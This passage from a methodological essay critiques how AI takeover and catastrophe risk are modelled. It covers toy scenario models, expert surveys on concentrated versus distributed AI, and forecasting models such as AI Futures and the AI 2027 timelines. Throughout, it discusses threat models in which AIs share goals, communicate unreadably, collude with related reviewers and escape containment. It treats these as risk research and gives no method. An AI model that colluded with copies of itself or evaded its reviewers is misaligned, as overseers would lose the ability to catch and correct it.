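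The rule for gradual loss is also suspect, because it produced the odd result that splitting up well-behaved AIs causes a catastrophe. Saltelli and colleagues say that analysts who vary everything at once nearly always find errors in their model, and this looks like one. Nothing in the argument for gradual disempowerment requires the AIs to come from different lineages, so a rule that better matches the argument might include only W and T.

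*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests another route to catastrophe, in which systems that share a model can all make the same error and the damage can spread through whatever depends on them, without any AI coordinating it. A rule for this route might require W, T and L, but not misaligned goals. Adding this rule to the original rules produces catastrophes in exactly the same runs as dropping the lineage condition from gradual loss.

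The two choices about the rules give four possible models. Some runs in the last two rows meet both rules, so the total is less than the sum of the two routes.

| Takeover needs | Gradual loss needs | Takeovers | Catastrophes | With one lineage (of 32) | With several (of 32) | Single changes to the all-yes run that prevent catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or R | W, T, several lineages | 6 | 14 | 6 | 8 | G, W |
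| C and R | W, T, several lineages | 2 | 10 | 2 | 8 | G, W, C, R |
| C or R | W, T | 6 | 19 | 11 | 8 | W |
| C and R | W, T | 2 | 17 | 9 | 8 | W |

Whether more lineages are safer depends on the rule for gradual loss. One lineage looks safer in the first two models and more dangerous in the last two. Someone who ran only the original model would have concluded that extra lineages slightly raise the risk, but that result came from a choice made in writing the second rule.

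*Multi-Model Probabilistic Programming* (2022) proposes automating this kind of check. Software compares a model with its neighbours, each of which differs from it by one modelling decision, to check whether they support the same conclusion. This is a good minimum, but it again tests one change at a time, this time to the rules, so it could miss decisions that matter only in combination.

Restricting permissions works in all four models, which makes it the most robust result in the table. But it depends on the rules, which require wide permissions (W) for both routes in every version. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats authority as something that can contribute to a disaster, not as a condition of every pathway. A modeller who agreed would include a route that doesn't require W, and the result would no longer hold.

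Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, calls a model bad if data contradict it or if nobody has data that could support it. The takeover model is bad in this sense. Hodges thinks such a model can still help people reason, because it makes its assumptions visible and so prompts them to learn something about the world.

A bad model can also support what Hodges calls an a fortiori argument, which shows that a conclusion holds even in a case chosen to be unfavourable to it. In one of the 64 runs, all three safeguards work perfectly. The AIs have good goals, people can read everything and the reviewer is unrelated. Wide permissions and fast adoption across several lineages still lead to gradual loss, so imperfect safeguards won't prevent it either. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say what is wrong with the rule for gradual loss.

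### What a serious version needs

**Graded factors.** The related reviewer shows why a yes-or-no answer can be too crude. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. In one version of the test, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another version, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

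The reason is in the formula they use. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose an AI and a reviewer from the same model family each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Switching to a reviewer from another family, with the same error rate but a correlation of 0.26, lowers that to 8.2%. Staying within the same family but halving the reviewer's error rate lowers it to 6.3%. In this example, halving the reviewer's error rate helps more than switching families.

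A serious takeover model could use this formula in place of R, though it covers only honest mistakes. None of the AI models had a reason to protect a copy of itself, whereas the danger in *AI 2027* is that an AI would do so. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, even across companies, so the number of lineages should probably be treated as a matter of degree too.

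**Time steps.** Every factor in the small model keeps one value for the whole run, but a real company might widen an AI's permissions after a good year, and a change in one factor can cause a change in another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that race for commercial leadership while sharing the risk of catastrophe. In this model, three racing labs get through the takeoff period in 18 months, and a common rule on research spending would stretch it to 69 months. Adding labs makes each one race harder, provided the number of labs doesn't affect the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If every lab published its findings immediately, the race would slow to the coordinated pace.

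Gan's model is about research speed, but suppose competition also speeds up adoption, so that having several lineages switches T on. The three pairs in which extra lineages prevented a catastrophe would then become gradual losses, so under the original rules extra lineages would never help.

Once runs unfold over time, the analyst has to compare whole histories, not just endings. Kwakkel, Auping and Pruyt did this for the copper market in *Dynamic scenario discovery under deep uncertainty*. They grouped runs by how the results changed over time, then searched for the conditions behind the undesirable patterns. For AI, the groups might be a sudden takeover, a slow slide, and a slide that people notice and reverse, though the small model can't produce the last of these.

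Some of the 64 runs combine settings that make little sense together. If all the important AIs come from one lineage, an unrelated reviewer has to be human, and in *AI 2027* humans can't keep up. A modeller who believes humans can't keep up should delete the 16 runs with L and without R.

This leaves four takeovers among 48 runs and raises the density of the box with G, W and L to 100%. Unreadable communication no longer affects the outcome, because a single lineage always has a related reviewer and the original rule requires nothing more. If takeover instead requires both C and R, communication alone decides the outcome inside the box. The indices would also need replacing, since the usual way of calculating them assumes that the factors vary independently.

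Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology*, recommend running every combination where possible, because that separates individual effects from interactions, and leaving out some if they are meaningless or take too much computing. For AI, the list of exclusions should be public, because anyone who drops 16 runs on the grounds that humans can't review the work is assuming one of the claims in dispute, and readers need to be able to see that.

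One person wrote all four rule sets in the table, which makes them a weak test. A better test would use rival rules written by people who disagree. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) show how to do this in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they asked 16 groups to model the same four workplace policies in a US county of about 100,000 people and to report the same five outcomes. The groups submitted 17 models, discussed the anonymous results with a facilitator, and then ran their models again.

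The discussion turned out to be necessary because, in the first round, the groups counted from different dates and so disagreed about how many days workplaces would be closed under a policy of keeping them closed. In a similar exercise on AI, groups would surely define "takeover" differently. After the second round, the models' rankings of the policies were mostly the same, but their estimates of the number of infections differed widely. It would also be useful for AI researchers with opposing views to agree on which deployments were more dangerous, even if they never agreed on how dangerous.

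Shea and colleagues could later compare their projections with 84 real counties. Nobody can do that for takeovers, so it is better to report the rival AI models separately than to average them. In the table above, two models have fewer catastrophes with one lineage and two have fewer with several. The average hides this disagreement because the totals are so close, at seven catastrophes in 32 runs with one lineage and eight with several.

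Climate researchers have run into a similar problem with averaging. Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, built 100 model structures by swapping components such as the damage caused by warming. They worked out the best policy for each structure and tested each policy in every structure. Then they picked the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much worse a policy does than the best one for that structure. That policy reaches full decarbonisation in 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that does best on average when every structure is counted equally.

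An AI version could swap takeover rules in the same way, but AI researchers would have to write most of the components first, whereas Rennels and colleagues could take theirs from a large published literature. JGCRI's *Experimental Design*, a guide to running large ensembles of the climate and energy model GCAM, says building the ensemble is typically the hardest and most laborious step even in climate work.

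**Outcomes fixed before the runs.** Simulations are easy to change and rerun, which Siepe and colleagues see as both a strength and a reason for caution. A researcher can keep adjusting a model until it gives an attractive answer, without meaning to cheat. Siepe and colleagues provide a template for registering a simulation's aims, conditions and measures in advance, and suggest that researchers with opposing views design studies together. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) want outsiders to attack the core assumptions of influential AI models, and want forecasting institutions to be independent of the companies whose futures they predict.

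Even with this small model, someone could choose which outcome to report after seeing the results. They could make the number of lineages look unimportant by reporting catastrophes, or decisive by reporting takeovers.

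## What expert surveys say about concentrated and distributed AI

Surveying experts is another way to get beyond one modeller's judgement. Several groups have asked experts whether one organisation or many will have the most advanced AI, which is close to asking how many lineages there will be.

### Listing the possible futures

Morphological analysis is a way to list possible futures and remove the ones that contradict themselves. The analyst picks the factors that matter, lists a few possible states for each, and compares the states two at a time. If two states can't both hold, the analyst removes every combination that contains both.

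Comparing pairs of states takes much less work than examining every combination. Fourteen factors with three or four states each make about 15 million combinations, but only about a thousand pairs. If two of those factors have three states each, ruling out one pair of their states removes a ninth of all combinations. The UK Government Office for Science narrowed down its AI scenarios this way.

Morphological analysis shows which futures are possible, but not how they turn out. Scenario discovery can search for the conditions behind a catastrophe only because a model has already calculated the outcome of every run. In morphological analysis, people have to supply the outcomes, often through a survey.

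### An early survey on who will have advanced AI

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, came closer than other early studies to asking experts about deployment. They divided the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of takeoff and the strength of international governance. They report 47 possible conditions across these dimensions but list only 46. Choosing one condition from each dimension gives 15,116,544 combinations.

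They asked people to rate how likely each condition was, and how much impact it would have on society and security if it occurred. They received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. The dimension they call diffusion covers who has advanced AI when it arrives:

| Diffusion | Meaning | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One lab or government programme has it | 0.75 | 0.38 |
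| Multipolar | Leading companies in several countries have it | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Decentralised | Anyone can get it through open-source networks | 0.40 | 0.49 |

A high impact score seems to mean a harmful impact, since international cooperation scored only 0.13. On that reading, respondents thought centralised AI would be more dangerous than multipolar or decentralised AI, but less likely than either. Multiplying impact by likelihood, as is common in risk management, puts multipolar AI first at 0.37, followed by centralised AI at 0.29 and decentralised AI at 0.20.

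That ranking is rough because the three likelihoods add up to 1.53, so they can't be the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each condition independently and described the task as ranking options rather than predicting.

Another pair of ratings compares AI as one agent with AI as many services. An "AI ecology", based on Drexler's services, scored 0.32 for impact and 0.66 for likelihood, while AGI scored 0.74 and 0.51. We can't tell whether these ratings seem to favor services because of the arrangement or because of another difference between the descriptions. The AGI in the survey could improve itself until it became superintelligent, and the description of the ecology didn't mention this.

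The sample was also small and partly self-selected. The researchers approached universities, AI companies and risk organisations, then widened the search to alignment forums and conferences on existential risk, where people are likely to be unusually worried about AI. Respondents rated their own expertise, and the answers of those with only basic knowledge varied widely. Many people found the impact questions too speculative to answer with confidence, which may be why so few completed them. The impact and likelihood columns therefore come from partly different groups. Both date from 2022, when AI could do far less.

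### Why averages can't show interactions

Kilian and colleagues wanted to know how the conditions combine, so they gave each pair of conditions a score by averaging the two separate ratings. For example, here are the impact scores for two kinds of diffusion at two speeds of takeoff, worked out from their ratings:

| | Fast takeoff (0.88) | Slow takeoff (0.20) |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised (0.75) | 0.815 | 0.475 |
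| Decentralised (0.40) | 0.640 | 0.300 |
| Difference | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Centralisation adds 0.175 in both columns. It would add the same amount alongside any other condition, because each average is half of one condition's rating plus half of the other's. But centralisation could easily matter more in a fast takeoff, when nobody else has time to catch up. Experts who believed this could not say so in the survey, and the averages would have hidden it anyway.

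Averaging is more obviously wrong for likelihood. Centralised AI scored 0.38 and an arms race scored 0.67, so averaging gives the pair about 0.53. But the two together can't be more likely than centralised AI itself, so the pair should score no higher than 0.38.

The consistency check doesn't seem to have removed much either. The only example they give of a removed pair is a condition matched with itself. They kept 1,120 pairs, although 46 conditions can form only 981 pairs across different dimensions. (The extra pairs may involve three superintelligence scenarios that they define separately in an appendix.)

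They then used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into four groups with similar scores, and wrote a scenario for each group. In the most dangerous scenario, "Emergence", a non-Western state in an arms race develops centralised AI through a fast takeoff. Centralised AI and a fast takeoff both scored high on impact and fairly low on likelihood, so the algorithm would place them near each other even if neither made the other more likely or more harmful.

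Kilian and colleagues call this exploratory modeling, but Bankes used the term for running a model to find out what follows from each set of assumptions. Their study has no rules that turn assumptions into outcomes, so it doesn't contradict the forum author who had seen no computational exploratory modeling in AI governance by 2026. It does show that a group of researchers can list the factors and collect ratings from dozens of people, which is a useful part of the work.

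### What 272 experts said about power

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger survey. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see each other's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

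The experts considered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage of another kind, such as a worldwide authoritarian lock-in.

Two of the five most severe risks are about how many actors have power. In "power centralization", AI concentrates power and resources in certain groups. In "competitive dynamics", companies or states race each other and release unsafe systems.

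| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 17% | 7% |

So the experts were about equally worried about too few powerful actors and about several racing each other. These worries are compatible, since a race can end with one winner, but they make it hard to use the survey to argue for either concentrating AI or spreading it out.

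The experts expected safeguards to reduce the risk from competitive dynamics more than the risk from centralisation. Saeri and colleagues caution that a risk may fall more only because it started higher, but competitive dynamics started slightly lower, so that can't explain the difference. One expert thought centralisation would persist because the organisations that build AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits. However, not all the experts rated both risks, and each had to imagine what the safeguards would be.

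When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralization. Only weapons and cyberattacks did better, with 26.8%.

The 18% figure has a 95% confidence interval of 12% to 25%, and only 80 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in power centralization. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than others, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The definition also includes an unfair distribution of benefits, and $100 billion is small next to the world economy, so some experts may have been imagining a large economic loss and others a permanent dictatorship.

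The survey also did not measure the number of lineages. One company could hold all the power with five unrelated models or with a million copies of one model. For *AI 2027*, that difference could determine whether the AIs are able to conspire.

### Scenarios that vary concentration on purpose

Two groups have written sets of scenarios in which concentration is one of the main variables. In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight futures. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, and revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers. The interviewees regularly named the centralisation of AGI development as important, so it became one of the two axes along which the scenarios vary. The other is who gains power.

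| | The US gains | US adversaries gain | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues say the scenarios are meant to show that centralisation is a crucial determinant of the outcome. The table can't show this, because every outcome appears in both rows. Centralisation might still make some outcomes much more likely than others, but the team gave the scenarios no probabilities and chose them for their potential impact rather than their likelihood.

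The assumptions listed under each scenario are more useful. Pavel and colleagues took the idea of listing them from Dewar's assumption-based planning. The scenario in which a coalition of democracies leads requires the US to stay ahead in research and talent, its allies to cooperate on restricting chips, and developers to make AGI reliable. It also assumes that a technical lead brings a geopolitical advantage, which they admit is unclear, because a close follower might get most of the benefits. The scenario could depend critically on any of these four assumptions, and a reader can dispute each one separately.

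The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis to build its five scenarios. It began with 25 factors and kept nine that seemed important for policy and reasonably independent. These included whether one developer is at least a year ahead, whether powerful models are free to download, and whether a method exists for aligning very capable AI. Each factor was a yes-or-no question, which gave 512 combinations. The Centre discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

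Some of the discarded combinations are debatable. One rule excludes futures in which the US and China start an all-out AI race before AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, but governments might race because they expect AI to reach that point. Another rule excludes futures without an international agreement in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone else but the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Those conditions contradict each other only if the leading developer is American, so the rule also removes every future without an agreement in which a Chinese developer is a year ahead.

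These two rules remove 176 of the 512 combinations. To its credit, the team published the rules; otherwise nobody could have found the problem. The team also dropped some plausible combinations that seemed less relevant to policy. This is reasonable for choosing scenarios that officials will read, but it means that counting the remaining combinations isn't a reliable way to tell how often concentration leads to trouble.

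The team first assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict. Some of the 20 outside experts who gave feedback thought the rivals might instead settle into a long standoff, so the arms race scenario now includes both endings.

The stories can still suggest which factors work together. In the Plateau scenario, from the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, AI is widely available in both endings. In one, a huge training run disappoints and people get useful, cheap tools. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival publishes a similar model, and a group of researchers breaks the published model's safeguards. Uncensored versions spread online, and hackers use them for a wave of cyberattacks. Wide access is harmless in the first ending but disastrous in the second because the second ending's models are more capable. Separate ratings of "decentralised AI" and "capable AI" would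 not capture this interaction.

### Finding the questions that would change people's minds

Experts who disagree about the risk of catastrophe may disagree about almost anything that leads up to it. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to find which of these disagreements matter most. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 domain experts and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger AI poses over the next century. In an adversarial collaboration, people with opposing views work together to study their disagreement.

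The institute also asked people directly what would change their minds. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would substantially change it. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions.

They scored questions by how much the answer would be expected to change someone's forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%. An event with a 20% chance of happening would raise this to 30%, and its absence would lower it to 5%. The forecast moves by 20 points a fifth of the time and by 5 points otherwise, an average of 8 points. A shocking event that would raise the risk to 60%, but has only a 1% chance of happening, would move the forecast by an average of about 1 point. The second question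 sounds more dramatic, but the first is much better worth asking. (The researchers used a more elaborate score based on the same idea.)

Eight superforecasters then made quick forecasts on the questions. The most informative question was whether, by 2050, AI would cause large-scale deaths and people would fail to respond effectively. Learning the answer would remove about 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The second most informative, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would seriously restrict people's lives by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for over a year. A question about revenue from deep learning came third at 1.7%, just ahead of whether developers would have to spend more than $5 million trying to disable a power-seeking AI.

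For comparison, the researchers scored ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites, and the highest score was 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the project's questions to public forecasts.

Superforecasters seemed to give more weight to evidence of concrete harm, while experts seemed to care more about whether AI had become very capable and whether anyone had managed to align it. If that's right, a failed alignment test could alarm the experts but barely change the superforecasters' views. The evidence is weak, though, because the groups were small and nearly everyone in the expert group was already worried. Even the best question would leave about 94% of the superforecasters' uncertainty unresolved.

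None of the highest-scoring questions is about how many AI lineages there are, whether copies share memory, or who reviews their work. The question about restricting people's lives is the most closely related to these topics, since an AI needs wide permissions to freeze a bank account.

Conditional questions would suit these premises well. A survey could ask each expert for the risk of an AI takeover in four situations that differ in the number of lineages and in whether people can read what the AIs tell each other. Here are invented answers from two experts:

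| | One lineage, unreadable | Several lineages, unreadable | One lineage, readable | Several lineages, readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 20% | 8% | 6% | 6% |
| Second expert | 16% | 14% | 6% | 4% |

If both experts think the four situations are equally likely, both put the overall risk at 10%, so an ordinary survey would record them as agreeing. But the first expert thinks extra lineages help a lot when people can't read the messages and not at all when they can, while the second thinks they help a little in either case. The two would give a government different advice, and they now know which experiment bears on their disagreement.

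Six yes-or-no premises would produce 64 combinations, which is too many to ask most experts about. A simple model could shorten the list by showing which combinations change its outcome.

McCaslin and colleagues let their questions use any event that would shift a forecast, whether or not the event would change the risk itself. That is fine for finding warning signs but misleading for comparing deployment choices. For example, an expert who expects governments to merge all AI development into one project only in an emergency might give a high risk for worlds with a single lineage, even while believing that the merger makes people safer. A survey could avoid this by describing the same world twice, with the same models, rivals and year, and changing only the number of lineages.

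## What the published forecasting models vary and leave fixed

Researchers can test far more combinations of assumptions with a computer model than they could ask about in a survey. They have built two kinds of AI forecasting model. Timing models estimate when AI will reach some level of ability, and catastrophe models break a disaster down into the events that would cause it. For each kind, we can check what a user can change, what the model outputs, and whether deployment architecture is among the inputs.

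### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also maintains the most detailed timing model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains how it works. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power that goes into training a model, multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new method gets the same ability from half the chips, effective compute doubles. The model then goes through these steps:

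1. Effective compute grows as the leading company adds chips and its researchers find better methods.
2. At some level of effective compute, the AI becomes an automated coder. This means the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
3. The AI's research taste (its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them) keeps improving until it matches the best human researcher. The AI is then a superhuman AI researcher, and the company no longer needs human ones.
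4. AI now improves AI without human help. Depending on the settings, superintelligence arrives within months, or progress fizzles out until the company gets more chips.

Software efficiency, S, grows according to this equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

R is research effort, which is research taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, software that is four times as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep growing at the same rate.

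The speed of the last step therefore depends mostly on whether research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's median settings in December 2025, taste improves more slowly, so if it were the only thing improving, each doubling of AI's boost to research would take 20% longer than the one before. But in 38% of the simulations the doublings get faster.

Users can change all these numbers, along with the growth of computing power and staff. Only some of the default values come from data, and the team describes the rest as intuitive guesses. The published description has no setting for how many lineages exist, whether copies share a memory, who reviews their work or what the copies are allowed to do. The technical definition of an automated coder comes closest to a deployment assumption, since it lets the company use 5% of its computing power to run the AI coders.

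### Doubt about the numbers and doubt about the curve

People can doubt a model's numbers or its equations. The timing model published alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025 shows how different these doubts are.

One version of that model extrapolated the "time horizon" of AI, as measured by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. If an AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, it succeeds at 80% of the test tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In the model, the horizon started at 15 minutes and first doubled after 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to an exponential curve, on which every doubling takes equally long, and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one.

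Later in 2025, a computational physicist went through the code and published a long critique, which pointed out an odd feature of the second curve. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take

T × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

This never exceeds T/a, which is 45 months here, however large n gets. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value.

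The table applies this formula to two of the forecasters' requirements for a superhuman coder, six weeks and ten years of human work. It assumes a 2,000-hour working year and ignores any speed-up from AI doing research. The last column starts from an implausibly short 15 nanoseconds.

| Curve | Months to six weeks | Months to ten years | Months to ten years, starting from 15 nanoseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
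| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 | 73 | 234 |
| Each doubling is 5% shorter | 36 | 51 | 84 |
| Each doubling is 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 45 |

The choice between a six-week and a ten-year requirement moves the date by more than two years on the exponential curve, but by only eight months on the 10% curve. On the 10% curve, even an AI that starts 60 billion times worse arrives only eight months later. So there is little point in arguing about the requirement until people have settled on a curve. The original model attached no uncertainty to the 10%, even though it was one of the model's most important numbers.

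The critic also thought the arguments for this curve were weak. For example, the team cited a recent speed-up in the trend, but that could equally be a temporary bump or a switch to a faster exponential.

Lifland checked the critique for errors before it came out. He disagreed about method but agreed to drop one of the arguments for the curve, and his updated model put a range on the 10%. The team still prefers an accelerating curve, because if some future AI beats humans at tasks of every length, its time horizon must reach infinity on some date. This is a decent argument that the curve eventually bends upward, but it doesn't establish when the bend starts or how sharp it is, so it can't justify choosing 10% over 5%.

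The team then rebuilt the model and released the new version in December 2025. With Lifland's median settings, the predicted date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from new numbers, including slower growth in computing power and staff. The other three came mostly from changes to the model's structure. The old version had ignored diminishing returns to software research, left out the computing power that experiments need, and overestimated how much half-finished automation would help, partly because of a bug. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that these modeling changes shifted the team's views more than the new evidence did.

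The new version lets users choose an exponential curve. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, this moves the forecast date for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Also cutting the doubling time to about four months, which fits the more recent data, moves the date to 2030. Tests therefore need to vary the curve and the doubling time together.

Testing a curve's predictions is a better way to choose one than arguing from first principles. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, fitted several curves to past data on four measures of AI ability, then compared how well each predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. This test can rule out a curve that predicts poorly, but it can't show that the acceleration will last.

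### What moved the dates in 2026

The team updated its forecasts several times in 2026. These are the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave the automated coder a 50% chance of arriving:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the April change. New models had kept up the recent fast trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement rather than a measurement, and on a plain exponential with a four-month doubling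 time it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. The August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. On those estimates, uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

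This method has only three inputs, so it's easy to see which ones matter. The table varies one of Kokotajlo's estimates at a time, using other values the team mentions.

| Change | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in a survey | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
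| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The requirement was a big problem for time horizons, but here it changes the date by only a few months. The date depends much more on how useful AI is to programmers today, which people disagree about even though they are already using it.

For the other new method, the team fitted a curve that relates the leading AI company's revenue to the ability of its models, and then guessed how much a company with an automated coder would earn. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on an index of AI ability.

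All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found surprising and somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and they say they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The methods also share the rest of the model, so an error there could make all three wrong.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data and staff interviews. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when other companies' models were included.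 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In the August model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

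In one method, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Filtering runs is a sensible way to use new evidence, but it works only if the model's structure is right. When an observation falls in the most extreme 4% of the runs, the remaining runs may match it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues tried to explain the miss, but their preliminary analysis reached no strong conclusions.

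The researcher Ryan Greenblatt also underestimated the speed-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The forecasts moved because of the time-horizon trend, the level of ability required, and how much AI already speeds up research. None of the main reasons the team gave was about how companies deploy their AIs. But Kokotajlo had changed his mind about deployment too. In December 2025 he still expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, but no longer thought any one company would have as big a lead as OpenBrain has in the scenario. A smaller lead could change who can pause without falling behind, how many lineages matter, and whether two AIs can settle the future between them, but the timing model has no input for any of this.

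### Grading AI 2027

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their team's scenario against events and found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026, and by August they gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

The average covers very different results. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on a software engineering test by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. AI progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team originally graphed, which contained an error.

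In February the team also thought that AI's boost to software research was behind schedule. After METR's report in November, the team calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The change came partly from real progress and partly from better information, and it's hard to say how much came from each. It shows that a single percentage for the whole scenario can obscure changes in the quantity that matters most for what happens next.

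A pace score also can't measure whether the scenario's assumptions about deployment were right. The scenario has China merging its AI companies into one national project by mid-2026. As far as the team can tell, this hasn't happened, and the team counts it as a miss in its written comments. That miss could matter more than a year's delay to an argument that depends on each country having one important AI.

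The timing forecasts also leave out the AIs' goals, so every date in *AI 2027* could be right even if the goals it gives the AIs are wrong. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular kind of goals that the AIs have in the story.

### Models of catastrophe

Catastrophe models start from the other end. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree in which catastrophe requires all six of these conditions:

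- it is possible for an AI to improve itself until it is superintelligent;
- people build an AI that can start this process;
- containment fails;
- people's attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from causing harm.

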